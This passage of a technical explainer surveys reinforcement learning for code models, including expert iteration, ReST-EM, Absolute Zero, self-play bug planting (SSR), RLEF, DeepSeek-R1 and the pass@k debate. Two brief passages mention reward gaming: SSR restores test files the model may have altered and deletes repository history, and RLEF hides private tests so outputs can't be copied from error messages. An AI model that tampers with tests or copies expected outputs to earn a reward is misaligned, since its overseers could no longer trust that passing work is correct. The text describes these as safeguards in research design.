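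*DeepSearch* (2025) partly answers DeepSeek's objection. It builds tree search into reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so that the model explores more widely during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This shows that tree search during training can save more computation than it uses, at least for a small model on mathematics. The result doesn't cover code, where the system would have to run tests on many more programs.

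### Imitating successful attempts

AlphaZero's loop of search and imitation is an example of expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced. A network and a search procedure together form an "expert" that plays better than the network alone. The network learns to imitate the expert, which makes the next expert stronger. The search doesn't have to use a tree; for a code model, it can be as simple as writing many programs and keeping those that pass the tests.

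Zhang and colleagues tried one round of this with their tree search. They ran it on the APPS training problems, kept programs that passed more than 80% of the tests, and trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on them together with the human solutions. With ordinary beam search, the share of introductory problems the model solved rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. A model trained on programs from sampling and filtering also solved 7.9%, though it passed slightly fewer individual tests.

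*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used the same idea for reasoning in words. A model answers questions step by step, and the method keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. For each question it got wrong, the model is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model is then trained on both kinds of reasoning, and the process repeats. GPT-2 was too weak to start this process, even on arithmetic. Questions with only two possible answers also caused trouble, because lucky guesses let bad reasoning into the training data, much as weak tests let in bad programs.

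ReST-EM, a method from Google DeepMind, applied a simpler version to code. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS and Google's PaLM 2 language models. In each round, the model wrote 64 programs per problem, and the system kept up to ten that passed the tests. The limit of ten stopped easy problems from dominating the training data. They then trained the original model on these programs and used the newly trained model to write programs for the next round.

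They always started training from the original model because training the latest version further gave similar results on APPS but much worse ones on HumanEval. They also left out STaR's hints, which in early trials had led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

ReST-EM raised the APPS score by 5.6 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.4 for the largest. Both models did better than when they trained on human solutions, but ReST-EM had an advantage in that comparison because it could supply several solutions to each problem. In a fairer test on mathematics, with one solution per question from either source, training on the model's own solutions still worked better. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would naturally write.

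Almost all the gain on APPS came in the first round. After the second, scores on new problems from both APPS and HumanEval fell, while the score on the training problems kept rising. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted the small set of problems. On mathematics, with about three times as many problems, later rounds still helped a little. The largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. ReST-EM reused the same 2,342 coding problems in each round, whereas AlphaZero could train for 700,000 steps because its games kept changing.

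### What training on successes leaves out

ReST-EM looks like supervised learning, but it is closely related to REINFORCE. Its objective for one problem is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\, r(W) \log p_\theta(W \mid D) \,\big]$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the programs. The gradient is the average of $r(W)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(W \mid D)$. If the programs come from the current model, this is exactly the policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, every failed program contributes zero, so one can delete the failures and imitate the rest without changing the direction of the update.

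The only difference is the step size. Averaging over only the successes, instead of all attempts, divides the gradient by the success rate, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten counts ten times as much as it would in REINFORCE.

Training on successes is thus a policy gradient with no baseline and no negative examples. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so omitting it would not matter with unlimited fresh samples, but it matters considerably with eight. Suppose all eight programs begin with `n = int(input())`. Two then use the right algorithm and pass, while six use a wrong one and fail. Imitating the two successes makes the opening line more likely, although it had no effect on the outcome. With the average reward of 0.25 as a baseline, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The total for the opening line is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, so the update changes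 only the choices on which the programs differ.

When training leaves out the failures, the wrong algorithm becomes less likely only because the right one becomes more likely. Every program that the model happened not to write also becomes less likely, including correct ones, and over several rounds this can make its attempts more alike. Training also continues on problems the model already solves every time, where GRPO's advantages would all be zero.

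This loss of variety was not severe in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the original for every k they tested, although its lead was usually largest at k = 1. This kind of training may also harm calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes calibration worse, which is plausible because the model never trains on its own mistakes.

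Leaving out failures also makes training harder to destabilise and more tolerant of older data, because imitation always moves the model towards programs that passed the tests. Lowering a failed program's probability doesn't determine which other programs become more likely, and training can keep lowering it until it is close to zero. Singh and colleagues did not run a policy gradient on the same problems, so their results don't show how much ReST-EM lost by ignoring the failures.

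### Inventing problems and solving them

Code has no natural opponent to keep supplying new problems, so a model has to set them for itself. Each problem also needs a correct answer. If the model wrote the answers too, it could train on its own mistakes, but running the code can supply or check the answers.

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022) used puzzles in the form of short Python functions. A solution is any input for which the function returns True. In one puzzle that Codex wrote, the function checks whether `c + 50000 == 174653`, so the answer is 124,653. Running the function confirms this, and a time limit excludes slow solutions. The researchers released a million puzzles with solutions and found that a model could improve on new problems by training on puzzles it had written. But running the function doesn't show whether a puzzle is worth solving, and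 the Codex example needs only a subtraction.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also trained the model to choose problems of a suitable difficulty. One model plays two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of these three parts creates a task for the solver:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
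- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts as correct.
- Given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. Further pairs that the solver hasn't seen serve as tests.

A task enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids certain modules that could harm the system, and returns the same output when run twice. The last check removes programs whose output depends on chance, because a correct prediction could be marked wrong.

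The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $s$ on the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. This reward is meant to keep the tasks at the solver's level, as self-play in Go keeps the opponent at the player's level.

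Training began with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores, in per cent, before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Parameters | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points higher on coding than the best comparable model trained on human data, which used 12,000 problems. Most of its coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. It gained 3.0 and 0.3 points on the other two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but their table supports this only for mathematics. On coding, the 14-billion-parameter model gained no more than the smallest one.

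Training the proposer made little difference. When the researchers trained only the solver, starting from a general 7-billion-parameter model, the coding average was 54.8% instead of 55.2%, and the overall average was 1.4 points lower. The proposer could still benefit from the solver's training because both were the same network.

### Planting bugs in real projects

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a model practising only with a Python interpreter can learn how Python behaves but not what large software projects contain. They move self-play into real code repositories, where one copy of the model breaks a project and another repairs it. Their system, SSR, needs each project's source code and dependencies, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

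The model in the breaking role explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and plants a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The model in the repairing role receives the removed tests as a description of what the code should do, then tries to make all the tests pass.

The system checks every bug by running the project. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is added. Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. If the bug involves several files, restoring any one of them must fix at least one failing test, which shows that each change contributes. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the model has altered them. It also deletes the project's history so that the model can't find the original code there.

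The reward for a bug is −1 if it fails these checks, −0.8 if the repairing model always or never fixes it, and $1 - 1.8s$ otherwise, where $s$ is the model's success rate. The reward is 0.775 when the success rate is one in eight, but only 0.1 when it is one half. Failed repairs also become new bugs, which resemble mistakes a programmer might make while working on the code.

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a 32-billion-parameter model by self-play. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same projects with human bug reports and tests. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, and the self-play model had never seen such descriptions in training.

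The instructions for planting bugs mattered more than the difficulty reward. When the researchers only asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes to the project worked best. Rewarding every valid bug equally gave almost the same result as the full reward, which also depended on difficulty. Wei and colleagues think that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard. This result and the small effect of training the proposer in Absolute Zero suggest that self-play gains come more from a continuing supply of checked problems than from controlling their difficulty precisely. In SSR, training only on repairs of bugs from earlier runs also did worse than continuing to create new ones.

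### Unrealistic bugs and silent groups

Running the tests can confirm that a bug breaks something, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to create bugs in short programs through unrestricted edits and to repair them. The model got steadily better at repairing its own bugs, but its score on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The bugs it invented had become difficult in ways that rarely occur in practice.

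Choi and colleagues countered this with 900 reference bugs from people and language models. The bug-writing role earned a bonus for edits that resembled these bugs, and the repairing role sometimes practised on them directly. The average repair rate was 7.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. The rate doubled on bugs from language models, a gain of 11 points, but rose by only 3.4 points on bugs involving people. Wei and colleagues' bugs may have stayed more realistic because they were made by deleting or reverting real code.

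Self-play can also produce problems that are too hard or too easy. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts at each. The model failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three. It would therefore have learned nothing from 79.4% of the bugs under GRPO, even though all of them had passed the checks.

A stronger model, the teacher, solved 17 of the 47 impossible-looking tasks at least once in four attempts. SWE-growth uses the teacher in two stages. First, the student imitates the teacher's repairs on tasks where the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least half the time. The student then tries again, and GRPO trains it on tasks where it now sometimes succeeds but still does worse than the teacher. In a small trial, after a few steps of imitation, the student sometimes solved and sometimes failed three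 of five tasks that it had always failed before.

Liang and colleagues compared several ways of training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitation of the teacher only | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher, simpler selection of tasks | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

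Self-play alone gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, about as much as scores vary between repeated evaluations. Liang and colleagues tested their own version of SSR, with a different model and only 101 starting issues, so their result doesn't contradict the 7.8-point gain Wei and colleagues reported. A model trained to imitate the teacher, using more than 6,500 tasks, achieved most of SWE-growth's improvement on SWE-bench Pro. But it got worse at the command-line work in Terminal-Bench, which none of the models had practised, while every version of self-play improved. The teacher scored 38.5% and 42.1% on the two benchmarks, so SWE-growth's student was still far from matching it.

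## Reasoning before answering, and acting over many steps

CodeRL's model had to begin its answer with the first line of the program. Most models that later made large gains from reinforcement learning first write out a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, in which they can compare algorithms, work through an example or correct a mistake. Many of them can also run a draft of the program and revise it before submitting an answer.

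### How a test result trains the reasoning

The tests run only the finished program, but the reasoning and the program come from the same model in one continuous text. If $Z$ stands for the reasoning and $W$ for the program, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(W) \Big( \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, D) + \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, Z, D) \Big) \Big]$$

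The reward therefore scales the update for the reasoning tokens as well as the program tokens, and nobody has to judge the reasoning or write examples of it.

Suppose a model begins 80% of its attempts by planning a brute-force solution, and 10% of these pass the tests. It begins the other 20% by checking how large the inputs can be, and 40% of these pass. The average reward is 0.16. With this as the baseline, the brute-force attempts have an average advantage of −0.06 and the others have +0.24, so training makes the model check the input size more often.

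Reasoning also gives the model more computation. The network does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so a model that starts by writing the program has to choose an algorithm almost immediately. However, long attempts are slow to generate, and one reward now covers thousands of extra tokens.

### OpenAI's models in programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how its first reasoning models did on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. OpenAI simulated contests held after the models' training data ended, using the full tests and time limits. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, so a contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead of them about ten times out of eleven.

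| Model | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason first | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for the jump from GPT-4o to o1, but it did not publish how it pretrained either model, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The step from o1 to o1-ioi is easier to interpret because OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, which added 134 points. The selection strategy added another 407. CodeRL had likewise gained more from filtering and repair than from reward training.

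OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which set six problems, divided them into subtasks, and allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, generated random test inputs, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups using a learned quality score and the programs' test failures, with weights tuned on earlier olympiads. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

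o3 later scored 396 on the same six problems. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,024 attempts and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, with no other selection rule. While reasoning, o3 often checked its fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs on small inputs. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's engineers had built similar checking into o1-ioi's strategy.

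The hand-built strategy was therefore unnecessary for a gold-medal score. But OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1 and reports no experiment that prevented o3 from checking its programs this way, so it's unclear how much this checking contributed.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe for code

DeepSeek described its training method in much more detail. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without a warm start. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The prompt specified only that the model should reason and then answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. For contest problems, an answer was correct if it passed the tests.

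Each GRPO update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The questions covered mathematics, science, logic and code, and the coding data included 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real projects. To get enough tests for the contest problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated them. DeepSeek discarded any test on which accepted solutions gave wrong outputs, then chose tests that exposed mistakes in rejected solutions.

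R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, then spiked after update 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, so the higher limit may explain part of the spike.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four stages. The table compares both with V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek had built from the same base:

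| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 36.2% | 1134 | 42.0% | 49.6% |
| R1-Zero | 50.0% | 1444 | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand cleaned-up examples | 57.5% | 1534 | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 1687 | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| R1 after imitating about 800,000 examples | 64.6% | 1746 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
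| R1 after final reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 2029 | 49.2% | 53.3% |

DeepSeek used easier contests than OpenAI did to calculate ratings, so their ratings aren't comparable. The model o1 is rated 2061 in DeepSeek's table and 1673 in OpenAI's.

Most of the examples in the third stage were correct answers sampled from the model, as in expert iteration. R1 improved on R1-Zero mainly on the harder LiveCodeBench problems, raising the score from 59% to 83% on medium ones and from 17% to 34% on hard ones. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy ones.

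R1 improved much less on Aider-Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified, which test ordinary software work. DeepSeek says it used little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking them takes so long. Training R1-Zero and R1, excluding pretraining, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at an assumed rental price.

### Write, run, read the error, revise

Schulman called answering questions a contextual bandit problem because the model makes one decision and gets one reward. That still applies when the model reasons first, as long as it writes everything itself. But if it can run a draft of its code and read the result, it receives text that it didn't write and can't fully predict. It then has to respond to that text, as a player responds to an opponent's move.

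In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models in this way on contest problems from CodeContests. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the public tests. If any fail, the model receives the error messages and failed tests and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The system then runs the last program on private tests as well. Because these stay hidden, the model can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages.

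The final program earns +1 if it passes everything and −1 otherwise, and any response without valid code costs 0.2. Gehring and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty. Their critic makes one prediction before each response instead of one per token, and every token in the response gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A_t = -V(c_t) + \sum_{i=t}^{T} R_i$$

Here $c_t$ is everything written before response $t$, including the test results, and $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$. Suppose the first response contains no valid code, the second fails a public test and the third passes everything. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are −0.2, 0 and +1. If the critic predicted −0.3 at the start and −0.6 before the last attempt, the first response gets an advantage of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the third gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so training reinforces the successful repair more strongly than the first response.

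The table shows the share of 165 test problems solved when a model could write three programs and submit one. The model wrote them either independently or as successive revisions.

| Model | Training | Three independent programs | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | Single programs | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | With revisions | 9.5% | 16.0% |
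| 70 billion parameters | None | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | Single programs | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | With revisions | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the models gained little or nothing from error messages and often submitted the same program again. After training, they made larger changes and repaired more programs. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the messages with ones from an unrelated problem, the trained models made far fewer successful repairs, so the improvement didn't come only from writing three programs that were more varied. Training the larger model to imitate successful runs instead left it at 27.2%.

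The researchers also tried CodeRL's setup, in which one model writes programs and another repairs them. The 8-billion-parameter pair solved 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for the single model trained on whole episodes.

### Training on repositories

Large software projects are harder to run than contest programs. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided running them during training. They gave Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, a bug report with the relevant files and asked it to reason and then write a fix. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the developer's fix. They could therefore draw on a collection of about 11 million code changes from GitHub, but the method brought back program aliasing, because a correct fix that looks different from the developer's gets a low reward. Rewarding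 only exact matches worked worse, and the average reward stayed near zero.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for models below 100 billion parameters. But the system wrote 500 fixes for each issue and chose one using tests the model had generated. With 20 fixes per issue, it scored 33.6%.

A simpler test gave the model the right files and one attempt:

| Model | Correct format | Solved | Solved, as a share of correctly formatted answers |
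|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that most of the gain over Llama came from learning the required format. Llama may have managed the format mainly on easier issues, so its 44% probably overstates its skill. The comparison with imitation is fairer, and reinforcement learning solved 26 more of the 500 issues than imitation did.

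Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model couldn't learn from interaction, because a fixed procedure found the files and ran the tests. Later in 2025, DeepCoder's developers trained an agent called DeepSWE, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. During training, the agent itself explored each project, edited files and ran commands, and it earned a reward only if its final changes passed the tests.

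CodeMidas and other task collections of 2026 use the same kind of episode. The agent program, or harness, supplies the model's tools and formats the results, so a model trained in only one harness may come to depend on that harness's commands. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* describes a way to train open models inside several real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

Agents now attempt far larger tasks than the single functions in HumanEval, which Wei and colleagues considered too easy to be a useful test in 2025. By 2026, Xiaomi's CodeMidas-trained model could complete most of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks but still struggled to write entire programs.

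### Why the early gains were small

Almost everything changed between CodeRL and R1-Zero, so the later success doesn't by itself show what had held the early attempts back:

| | CodeRL (2022) | RLEF (2024) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.77 billion | 70 billion | 671 billion |
| Coding problems | 5,000 | about 12,700 | 17,000 from contests, plus 8,000 bugs |
| Update rule | REINFORCE with a greedy baseline | PPO | GRPO |
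| Before the final program | nothing | up to two earlier attempts and their test results | thousands of tokens of reasoning |
| Main comparison | 2.00% → 2.20% on APPS | 27.5% → 40.1% on CodeContests | 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, against 36.2% for V3 |

The choice of update rule probably explains the least. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. ReMax, which like CodeRL uses the reward of a greedy answer as its baseline, scored lowest but still more than doubled the starting score.

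An algorithm's settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics, PPO with the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ did much worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda = 1$ it nearly matched GRPO. Researchers in 2022 could have made this change if they had known to try it.

The number of problems doesn't explain much either, since RLEF used only two and a half times as many as CodeRL. Bad tests may have done more harm. When AlphaCode's team checked a sample from APPS, most of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

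The evidence that the starting model mattered is much stronger. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, didn't improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, but size isn't a strict requirement. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it can't have learned to reason by copying o1's successors.

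In one experiment, DeepSeek trained two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first received more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The second was trained only to imitate the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, a procedure called distillation.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 47.0% |
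| Distillation from R1 | 57.2% | 72.6% |

The smaller model could carry out much better reasoning than it discovered through its own trial and error. This suggests that early code models lacked good reasoning to reinforce, and that more of the same training wouldn't easily have supplied it. It doesn't make imitation the better method in general, because producing the examples required reinforcement learning on a far larger model. DeepCoder later gained another 7.6 points by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model, so the gains from the two methods can be combined.

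A good starting model wasn't enough either. In the RLEF experiments, training the 70-billion-parameter model to write each program in one attempt raised its score only from 25.9% to 27.3%, and the same training lowered the smaller model's score. These runs used a capable model, thousands of problems and PPO, but allowed no long reasoning or revision. When Gehring and colleagues allowed revisions, the gain was 12.6 points. This is the best evidence that the one-shot format limited the early systems. It isn't conclusive, because Gehring and colleagues cite another experiment from 2024 in which PPO with a pass/fail reward substantially improved a 34-billion-parameter code model that also wrote each program in one attempt.

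More compute helps a model that can already learn from its attempts. OpenAI found that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. But when nearly every attempt fails, more compute mostly produces more failures. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, while RLTF's took about a day on four machines. DeepCoder started from a model that could already reason and used only about 13,000 GPU-hours, so part of R1-Zero's compute went into learning to reason.

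The early systems most likely gained little from reinforcement learning because weak models had to write a whole program without reasoning first. More problems and compute would have helped mainly once stronger models could reason before answering. No experiment has tested this directly by giving a 2021 model long reasoning and modern amounts of compute.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning works best on a model that already succeeds some of the time, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the trained models did better than the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on mathematics, code and visual problems.

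Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 3% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues followed one model through GRPO training and measured it on 821 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
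|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

For code, they compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on 12,000 problems. On a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the original had not solved. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, but a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

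The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's mathematics answers, which suggests that it could have written them. The trained model's pass@k was lower partly because its answers were less varied, but sampling from it more randomly didn't close the gap. Distillation, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes success possible but also limits the search, because answers far from what the model would normally write are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

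Bunel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Karel in 2018, when reward training improved the network's first choice but not the best of its 50 choices. The RLEF results partly fit this pattern, because the 70-billion-parameter model's lead over its untrained version shrank but did not disappear. The lead was 12.6 points with three programs and 4.2 points when the model could write 100 and submit ten. Yue and colleagues themselves name interaction over several turns as a promising way past the limit.

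Their training runs were also fairly short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL (2025) replied that prolonged training can make some problems solvable that the original model fails even with extensive sampling. But in one extended run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), performance on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. The researchers restored stability by resetting the optimiser and measuring the KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model for this penalty every 400 updates.

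Greater reliability is also a poor explanation for Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, in which a model went from solving none of a family of tasks to solving nearly all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* controls the pretraining too, so the researchers know what the model had seen before reinforcement learning began. It compares reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own correct answers on the same prompts.

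Both sides can be right about different kinds of training. A short run on a fixed set of problems mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it already finds, while a suitable sequence of tasks can build one skill on another. Whether a model counts as having an ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has the ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but it would rarely give a programmer a working program.

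### How far the gains spread

Nair claims that gains don't spread far from the training tasks to other kinds of task, which leaves open whether they spread to harder problems of the same kind. R1's results fit this claim. R1 scored 29.7 points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench, but only 7.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 points higher on Aider-Polyglot.

RLEF's larger model trained only on contest problems, yet it also improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on a version of HumanEval with more tests. SWE-RL's model trained only on bug fixes and improved at writing functions, predicting what code does, and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original Llama model already scored 70.9% when Wei and colleagues accepted answers in a looser format, so most of the gain came from better formatting. On predicting a program's input from its output, the score rose from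 60.5% to 71.6%, though training by imitation reached 68.4%.

Gains in one kind of programming can therefore carry over to related kinds, but they tend to be smaller there. At Nair's company, Cursor, product developers and model trainers work side by side to bring the useful tasks into training. According to Latent Space, the company uses reinforcement learning to update its code-completion model about every two hours.
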